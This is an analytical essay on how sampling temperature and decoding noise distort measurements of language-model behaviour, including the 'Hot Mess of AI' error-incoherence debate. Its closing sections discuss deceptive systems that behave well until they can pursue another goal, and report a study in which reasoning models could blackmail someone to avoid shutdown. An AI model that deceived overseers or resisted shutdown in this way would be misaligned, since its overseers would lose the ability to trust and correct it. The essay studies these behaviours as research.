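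The efficiency measure, which divides the benchmark's error by the model's error, can make the same network look worse than it is. The benchmark averages two separately sampled answers, which cancels some of the decoder's noise and gives a variance of 0.031. A perfect network produces one combined answer with a variance of 0.008, and the decoder then adds its full noise variance of 0.04, for a total of 0.048. The network's efficiency is therefore 80%, but it would be 100% without decoder noise.

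The opposite error can occur if the decoder adds less noise when the model has both sources, since stronger evidence could concentrate the probabilities on fewer answers. If the decoder's variance fell to 0.01 in the combined condition, the same network would score 131%. This could explain why Llama-4 Maverick outperformed the benchmark. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines the sources nonlinearly, and a flexible nonlinear model (a random forest) fit its combined answers better than a weighted average. But a random forest could also capture changes in the answer distribution, so this result does not rule out a contribution from the decoder.

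The result for GPT-5 Mini is harder to attribute to sampling. In the path task, its error was 1% from the text and 20% from the image, relative to the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors were independent and unbiased, the best weight on the image would be about 0.25%. The text answers were nearly perfect, so they could have contained little decoder noise, yet adding the image affected the model's estimates. The reasoning it still did may have let it calculate the distance from the text, so the text and image answers may come from different procedures.

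Ma and colleagues' other benchmark uses the true values. It first corrects the answers from each source for constant errors of scale and offset, then calculates the weights from the variances and covariance of the remaining errors. For two sources, the weight on the text is

$$w_{text}=\frac{\sigma_{image}^2-c}{\sigma_{text}^2+\sigma_{image}^2-2c}$$

where $c$ is the covariance, which is positive when the text and image answers tend to be wrong in the same direction. With variances of 0.01 and 0.04 and a covariance of 0.005, the weight is 0.875. Adding independent decoder noise of 0.04 to each variance leaves the covariance unchanged and lowers the weight to 0.625. Calibration therefore does not remove the effect of sampling.

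Ma and colleagues do not specify whether the uncalibrated variances describe repeated answers to one stimulus or answers to different stimuli. If they describe answers to different stimuli, a model that answered 0.5 to every image would have an image variance of zero, and the benchmark would give all the weight to the images even though the model's answers to them were uninformative. The calibrated version avoids this problem because it measures errors against the true values, so it would give the images little weight.

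### Earlier answers in the prompt

Putting a model's own answers in later prompts can make sampling noise look like a sequential strategy. Suppose the model's average answer is 70% of the current value plus 30% of whatever it answered last time:

$$y_t = 0.7\,x_t + 0.3\,y_{t-1} + n_t$$

where $n_t$ is the sampling noise. Now compare a Kalman filter with a constant $K$ of 0.7, which carries forward its own internal estimate and adds noise only to the answer. Both give the same average answer to any sequence of stimuli. They differ after a random error. If the decoder happens to produce an answer that is 0.10 too high, the model that reads its previous answer will be 0.03 too high on the next trial and 0.009 too high on the one after. The Kalman filter's later answers do not change.

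The two accounts fit the average answers equally well but differ in their leftover errors, which have a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring trials in the first account and zero in the second. The sequential observer in BayesBench assumes independent errors. If the errors are correlated, it would describe the averages correctly but not how the model produced them. It would also overestimate the variance of the sampling noise by about 10%, because each answer contains remnants of earlier errors.

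A model's random early answers might also set the scale it uses for a whole session. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 to +50. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants per condition. Kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5-nano rated the sums under several conditions. When the prompt contained the model's own earlier ratings, the fitted curves varied widely across simulated participants. Some were nearly straight, while others jumped almost at once to an extreme rating and stayed there.

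This could happen if a model rates each new sum in proportion to its earlier ratings. If it first rates a £1 gain at 10 in one run and 20 in another, it may then rate a £2 gain at 20 in the first run and 40 in the second, so a single random draw would have doubled the slope of the whole curve. But the order of the sums also differed between simulated participants, so sampling may not be the only cause. Repeating each participant's session in the same order would separate the effects of sampling and order, since any difference between that participant's curves would have to come from sampling or residual randomness.

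Other designs limit this feedback. In their second study, Marks and Vollberg kept earlier choices out of the prompt so that a model could not base new gambles on its previous ones. In their letter-counting task, Xue and colleagues made "WAIT" the model's response to every letter except the last, so direct and reasoned answers to a sequence followed the same history.

### Choice models with an inverse temperature

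When a model chooses between options instead of estimating a number, the noise term is usually an inverse temperature, $\beta$. If options A and B have values $V_A$ and $V_B$, the fitted probability of choosing A is

$$p_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_A-V_B)}}$$

The model chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always chooses the higher-valued option when $\beta$ is very large. Although $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature, it depends on the network as well as the decoder's temperature $T$. If the network's logit gap is $g$ times the difference in value, then $\beta = g/T$, so $g$ can be calculated from a fitted $\beta$ only if $T$ is known.

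Two studies from 2026 fit parameters of this kind. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* fits a sharpness parameter, and Marks and Vollberg fit a parameter to choices between a gamble and a sure sum. Two other 2026 studies avoid sampled choices when they measure direct answers. Xue and colleagues analyse the scores behind the answers, and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) uses greedy decoding.

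| Study | Fitted quantity | Decoding | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* | Sharpness of the final choice | No temperature reported | 1 is probability matching, and a very large value is maximising |
| Marks and Vollberg | Inverse temperature and loss aversion | 0.5 requested, actual value unknown | How closely choices follow value, and how much losses outweigh gains |
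| Xue and colleagues | Weight of each letter in the sequence | Fitted to scores before sampling | How evidence at each position affects the answer |
| Cacioli | Weber fraction | Greedy | The relative difference a model needs to tell two quantities apart |

Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model through OpenRouter, which did not report the temperature actually used. The two models they studied most closely, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, are among the most likely to have run at a fixed default instead.

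Sampling temperature affects the fitted inverse temperature, $\beta$, more than it affects loss aversion, $\lambda$, which is how many times more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. Suppose a model's logit gap in favour of a 50:50 gamble is $0.5G - 0.6L$, where $G$ and $L$ are the possible gain and loss in pounds. At a sampling temperature of 1, the fit gives a $\beta$ of 1 and a $\lambda$ of 1.2. At 0.5, the sampled log odds are $G - 1.2L$, so $\beta$ doubles, but $\lambda$ is still 1.2 because it is the ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight, and temperature scales both equally.

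The estimates of $\lambda$ across nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with a standard human estimate of about 2.25. An unknown temperature is therefore a weak objection to the finding that these models show little loss aversion. Trials with only losses are less informative about $\lambda$, because it multiplies the value of both options and so has the same effect as a change in $\beta$. Marks and Vollberg do not interpret $\lambda$ when they fit those trials alone for this reason.

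Estimating $\lambda$ also requires some inconsistency in the choices. A greedy version of the model in the example would accept every gamble whose gain was more than 1.2 times the loss. If the experiment included ratios of 1.1 and 1.3 but none between them, any $\lambda$ in that interval would fit equally well. Marks and Vollberg do not interpret $\lambda$ when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices. In their second study, this rule left only one of six combinations of language model and condition for which they could interpret $\lambda$. Sampling noise can thus help an analyst measure a strategy, because the analyst can use the choice probabilities to tell how close each decision was.

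Different temperatures are unlikely to explain all the differences in consistency between models. A higher temperature should make choices less consistent, but gpt-5-nano was more consistent than gpt-4o-mini even though it probably ran at the higher temperature of 1. It was one of five models that took the gamble on at least 94% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and on at most 10% when the gamble had the lower. gpt-4o-mini took the gamble on 54% of trials when the gamble had the lower expected value.

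In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, the other fitted parameters partially check whether sampling temperature explains why final choices become sharper with extended reasoning. A lower temperature multiplies every term in the choice equation by the same factor, so it should raise both sharpness and "choice inertia", the tendency to press the same button again. With extended reasoning, GPT-5's sharpness tripled, but its inertia fell from 1.45 to 0.05, the lowest value the fit allowed. Sharpness rose in all eight models tested at both reasoning levels, while inertia fell in seven and stayed at the minimum in the eighth. A lower temperature therefore cannot fully explain the change. The check does not establish the absolute level of sharpness.

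Xue and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by working with scores. They regress the difference between the two target letters' final scores on the sequence of letters, which gives a weight for each position. For direct answers, the regression's error term contains no sampling noise, so apart from residual randomness it is all misfit. They compare how the weights vary across positions and ignore their overall size, which depends on the range of the scores. Their comparison between direct and reasoned answers is less well controlled, because the Qwen models used different sampling settings in the two modes.

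Cacioli's results show that accuracy can improve gradually as comparisons get easier, even without noise. Models judged which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a Weber fraction of 0.20, which is within the human range and means that it needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart. Psychophysicists would usually attribute such a threshold in a person to noise in how the brain represents quantity. Under greedy decoding, however, the model should give the same answer each time it is shown the same pair. Its accuracy at a given ratio is the share of different pairs that it gets right, so the Weber fraction measures how errors vary between pairs rather than internal noise.

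### What a temperature sweep would settle

Running BayesBench at several temperatures, including zero, would show how much of $\sigma_{dec}$ comes from the decoder. The variance left at zero would be misfit and residual randomness. If an answer takes several tokens, the decoder's share may not rise in proportion to the squared temperature. If the fitted prior weight stayed the same at every temperature, Ma and colleagues' interpretation of it would not depend on the decoder. If the weight fell towards zero under greedy decoding, that would suggest that the answer distributions are skewed.

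In the example with variances of 0.01 and 0.04, lowering the sampling temperature would raise the calculated text weight from 0.62 to 0.80 and the efficiency from 80% to 100%. The same test could show whether Llama-4 Maverick still outperforms the benchmark under greedy decoding. In choice models, if halving the sampling temperature less than doubled the fitted inverse temperature, this would suggest that some apparently random choices are consistent responses that the value equation does not capture.

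The experimenter would need to reuse one saved history at every temperature, as with a second pass. Comparing this temperature sweep with one in which the model's new answers are added to the history would measure the effect of feedback.

Cost should rarely be an obstacle, since Marks and Vollberg spent about US$70 on model access for both studies. If a vendor fixes the temperature, repeated prompts can still separate sampling noise from misfit. Marks and Vollberg's public data contain many repetitions. When models rated sums in separate prompts in the first study, each of the 30 simulated participants rated every sum twice, giving up to 60 ratings of each sum per model. The spread of these ratings estimates the sampling noise, and the distance between their average and the fitted curve estimates the misfit.

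## Written-out reasoning and the split between systematic and variable error

When a reasoning model writes out its steps before answering, the decoder samples each token and the model uses it to compute the next logits. A random draw early in the reasoning can therefore change the evidence behind the answer, which violates the double-pass method's assumption that noise enters late.

Let $R$ be the written reasoning, or trace, and let $\Delta_R$ be the logit gap between answers A and B once the trace is complete. The model answers A when

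$$\Delta_R + TL > 0$$

where $TL$ is the sampler's noise on the last token, as before. On a second pass the model writes a new trace, so $\Delta_R$ changes too. Temperature now affects both terms, so the calibration line for one-token answers no longer applies.

### Forks in the reasoning

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that a single token can greatly change the rest of a text if the decoder happens to pick it. Its tests on GPT-3.5 found such forking tokens in unexpected places, including space characters.

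Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, mapped these forks in two open-weight models with eight billion parameters each, using 100 multiple-choice questions. They started with the greedy trace for each question. At each token in the trace (or each sentence, for the model trained to reason), they listed every next token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 200 continuations from each at temperature 1, and recorded the final answers. The answer probabilities stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few points. Noise in these traces is thus more uneven than the inference noise in the human card task, which built up as people saw more cards.

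Many smaller jumps are measurement artefacts. With 100 continuations from each point, an answer probability of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a jump of 10 points between neighbouring sentences could easily be chance. Bigelow and colleagues collected 1,000 continuations per branch for two questions and compared separate subsets. The differences between subsets shrank almost exactly with the square root of the sample size, as expected from sampling error. When they used only 5 to 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling neighbouring points between forks improved the estimates as much as collecting three to five times as many samples, but it did not help at the largest forks.

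Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced a model's variable decisions to what it had written in its reasoning. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate and selected eight prompts on which its answers varied. The model answered "yes" 46% of the time on average, and the spread across prompts implies that two runs of the same prompt would agree about 54% of the time. The researchers then sampled 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name, and one new continuation from each sentence in those traces. Certain kinds of sentence had similar effects wherever they appeared. For example, after writing that the candidate was overqualified, the model was much more likely to answer "no".

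### Locating the noise with nested samples

An experimenter can measure how much variation arises in the reasoning by sampling in two layers. The first layer is a set of traces for the same prompt. For each trace, the experimenter then keeps the text fixed and either reads the probability of each answer or samples the answer several times. If $Y$ is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, and $p_R$ is the probability of A after trace $R$, the law of total variance gives

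$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_R(p_R)+\mathbb{E}_R\big[p_R(1-p_R)\big]$$

The first term is the variance that arises in the reasoning, and the second is the variance from the final draw.

Suppose half of the traces give answer A a probability of 0.98 and the other half 0.06. The model then answers A 52% of the time, so the total variance is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.250. The two trace probabilities each lie 0.46 from their average, so the variance between traces is 0.46², or 0.212. The final draw contributes the remaining 0.038. About 85% of the variance therefore comes from the reasoning.

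Choosing only the final token greedily would barely change how often two runs agree. The model would answer A after half of the traces and B after the other half, so two runs would agree 50% of the time, compared with 50.1% when the decoder samples every token. Decoding the whole trace greedily would raise agreement to 100%, apart from residual randomness, but the single greedy trace could lead to either answer.

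The example also shows why reading the token probabilities once is no longer enough to calculate agreement. An experimenter who reads 0.98 after one trace would expect two runs to agree 96% of the time, and one who reads 0.06 after another would expect 89%. Both would conclude that the model was almost certain.

The same experiment can start from any point in the trace. Suppose that, after the first sentence, the chance of answering A is either 0.80 or 0.24, with equal probability. The next table gives the calculated agreement between two runs for increasing amounts of shared text.

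| Text that the two runs share | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50.1% |
| Prompt and first sentence | 65.8% |
| Prompt and whole trace | 92.4% |

Dividing each rise in agreement by 49.9%, the proportion of pairs that disagree when only the prompt is the same, gives a share of the variance. The first sentence accounts for 31%, the rest of the trace for 53% and the final draw for 15%. Macar and colleagues' résumé data would allow this calculation, because every original decision has a matching continuation from each sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately would instead measure its preference before it finishes reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore keeps forced answers separate from resampled ones when scoring a sentence's importance.

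Replaying a saved trace turns part of the internal noise into external noise, just as reusing a wording does. This requires a model that accepts saved reasoning as input, as open-weight models do. The letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues already has most of this design, because they read the scores for each answer after a trace. They would only need to sample several traces for each letter sequence. In the traces they inspected, the network's attention at the final answer went partly to counts the model had written, as one would expect if sampled text serves as evidence.

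It is uncertain how large the reasoning's share usually is. *ODAR* (2026) applies the same law to reasoning paths and choices of wording, but assumes that the paths dominate. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) found that tokens in the trace were harder to predict than tokens in the answer, with 1.15 to 1.73 times the loss per token, but much of that unpredictability could affect only the phrasing.

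### A measure of variable error

Agreement counts all answers, right or wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at error and asked how much of it recurs when a model repeats a task. They worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and released the paper in January 2026. For each question, they compared the model's average answer over many runs with the correct answer, and its individual answers with that average:

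$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

The ratio is 0 if the model makes the same error every time. It is 1 if the average answer is correct and all the error comes from scatter around it. Drugowitsch and colleagues split human errors in a similar way.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions from GPQA and "model-written evaluations", which ask a model about safety-related preferences, such as whether it would accept being switched off.

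| Task | What varies between runs | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Sampling and the worked examples in the prompt | 30 answers per question |
| Model-written evaluations | Sampling | 30 answers per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sampling during a programming task | 30 runs per task |
| Synthetic optimisation | Starting point | 4,096 starting points |

According to a check with 100 answers per question from o3-mini, 30 answers per question are enough for a stable average over a benchmark, but not for a precise estimate on each question.

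For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues drew ten random sets of few-shot examples (sample questions with answers, placed before the real question) and sampled three answers with each set. The variance they measured therefore combines the sampler's noise with sensitivity to the prompt. A double-pass experiment that used the same examples in both passes would count the prompt sensitivity as external noise. Comparing answers within and between the ten sets would separate the two sources.

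The appendix specifies a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95 for Qwen3's reasoning. For the commercial models, it specifies reasoning budgets and token limits but no temperature. Differences in error-incoherence between Qwen3 and the commercial models could therefore be partly due to different decoding settings.

The synthetic task has no sampling noise. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They ran the networks with greedy decoding from many starting points and calculated the variance of the final positions. A second pass from the same starting points should reproduce every path, so in double-pass terms this variance comes from the stimulus, even though the paper reports it alongside variance from repeated runs.

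### Reasoning length, model size and ensembling

Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, or with the number of actions, for every task and frontier model. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Because harder questions usually need longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also split the runs of each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but only slightly different accuracy. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

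On GPQA, by contrast, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors more variable, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. A more likely explanation is that a model reasons for longer when a particular run goes badly, although vendors do not publish how their budgets work.

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on questions with short reasoning, but higher error-incoherence on those with the longest reasoning, because bias fell faster with size than variance on those questions. On the hardest MMLU group, error-incoherence also tended to rise with model size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Bias also fell faster than variance as the networks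 grew in the synthetic task.

They also include an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The second group judged coherence by how well a single fixed goal explained each one's behaviour, not by whether it repeated its errors.

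Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size. By the same rule, if a model's squared bias and variance were equal for single answers, averaging 32 answers would lower its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. The network itself would not change, so error-incoherence depends on how the experimenter turns the network's outputs into answers.

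### How temperature changes the measure

Temperature has a similar influence. Take a question with two options, and score an answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is correct with probability $p$, its average score is $p$, so

$$\text{Bias}^2=(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{Variance}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{Error}=1-p$$

Dividing the variance by the error gives $p$, so for a single question, this simplified form of error-incoherence equals the probability of a correct answer.

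In the next table, the logit gap (correct answer minus wrong answer) is −1, so the model leans towards the wrong answer. The middle column gives the simplified measure. The last column gives the measure that Hägele and colleagues use in their main results, applied to the same one-letter answers. All values are calculated.

| Temperature | Squared error | Paper's main measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
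| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

Under greedy decoding the error looks entirely systematic, but at a temperature of 1 the same logits give an error that is about a quarter variance. When the gap is +1 instead, lowering the temperature raises the ratio of variance to error from 0.73 towards 1 while the error falls towards zero. For a set with one question of each kind, average variance divided by average error is 0.39 at a temperature of 1, 0.31 at 0.7 and zero under greedy decoding.

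The paper's main measure replaces squared error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and heavily penalises confident mistakes. It also uses a geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the ordinary average. Hägele and colleagues also asked the commercial models to state a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that always states 60% for the correct option then has no variance, however unsure it is. Greedy decoding would not necessarily bring the paper's measure to zero, because the few-shot examples would still vary. Other versions of the measure, including one based on squared error, gave the same trends with reasoning length.

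For single-choice answers scored by squared error, accuracy and agreement are enough to calculate the ratio:

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{1-P_A}{2(1-P_C)}$$

A noiseless probability matcher with accurate probabilities has $P_A = P_C$, so its error-incoherence is 0.5 at every difficulty. For a maximiser with a noise ratio of 1, error-incoherence falls from 0.56 at 80% accuracy to 0.37 at 55%. The maximiser's answers become less consistent as the task gets harder, but its error-incoherence falls because total error grows faster than variance.

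### Objections and replies

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the technical definition of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, and that the paper moves between the two. He also argues that a repeated error can come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. For example, the small networks in the synthetic task often failed to reach the target, but nobody would call them misaligned.

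The team accepted part of this criticism. One member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and said some passages had overstated the implications for alignment. The conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", but later versions of the paper and its summary use "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence". The revised summary also describes the relationship with model size as inconsistent. This is fair because, as RobertM points out, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3.

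He also objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence close to 1, even though it hardly ever made a mistake. The ratio can also rise while answers become more consistent. If variance falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and squared bias from 0.10 to 0.001, error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.91. A member of the team replied that developers already work to reduce total error, and that the ratio describes the errors that remain. That is a legitimate use, but a comparison of ratios should include the variance and bias, which the paper's appendix plots.

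A critic on the same forum questions the control for difficulty. It compares long and short runs of the same question, but a short argument may make only one wrong option plausible, while a longer one can make several plausible. Suppose the model is right half the time in both groups. If all its errors after short reasoning fall on one option, the squared-error version of the measure is 0.50. If its errors after long reasoning are spread evenly over three options, the measure is 0.67. The longer runs would have more variable errors, but the cause could be the question's list of options rather than the model's reasoning.

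*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs wrote longer traces when they struggled on a particular attempt, whereas trace length in Qwen3 was mostly a stable style. Dividing runs at the median length may therefore separate difficult attempts from easy ones in some models but do little to separate them in others.

The error-incoherence of the maximiser with constant noise falls as its mistakes increase. This is a counterexample to some commenters' view that the link with difficulty is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes. The measured rise in error-incoherence with reasoning length is therefore a real finding about these models and tasks. Its cause is still unknown, and the experiments do not show that reasoning for longer makes a model's errors more variable.

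### Variable errors and consistent aims

Hägele and colleagues conclude more broadly that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a capable system with one fixed, wrong goal should find the best action for that goal and take it each time, so its failures should repeat. RobertM complained that the paper ignores deceptive systems, which behave well until they have an opportunity to pursue another goal. A member of the team replied that such a system would consistently reach the wrong outcome, so its errors would count as bias.

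But a steady influence can also produce variable errors. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. They then took reasoning the model had written with the hint and moved opening portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence, because the hint had slightly shifted many steps.

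Suppose such a hint lowers the chance of a correct answer on a two-option question from 80% to 60%. The hint doubles the error rate and has the same influence on every run, yet the simplified measure is 0.6, so most of the error still counts as variance. A weak but persistent aim could act similarly, making one outcome somewhat more likely without determining it.

Random behaviour can be the best way to pursue a goal. In matching pennies, a player who wants to beat a skilled opponent should choose each action with probability 0.5. If an experimenter labelled one action as correct, they would measure an error-incoherence of 0.5, even though the player's goal never changed.

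A model could also settle on an aim during a run. If it formed one plan in half its runs and another in the rest, and carried out each reliably, its errors would vary between runs but be consistent within each. The team acknowledges that its measure does not cover consistency within a single transcript.

Macar and colleagues also tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences that formed a plan were among the hardest to remove, because the model tended to write something similar later. Successfully removing them changed the model's decision more than removing statements about self-preservation, which had almost no effect.

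Variable errors are therefore evidence against an aim that is the same on every run and strong enough to determine the answer, but weak evidence against an aim that only shifts the probabilities or that forms partway through the reasoning. To test for an aim that forms during a run, an experimenter could save each trace up to the point where a plan appears and sample many continuations from there. If continuations of the same trace mostly reached the same outcome, but different traces led to different outcomes, the model would be following a plan within each run despite its high error-incoherence.
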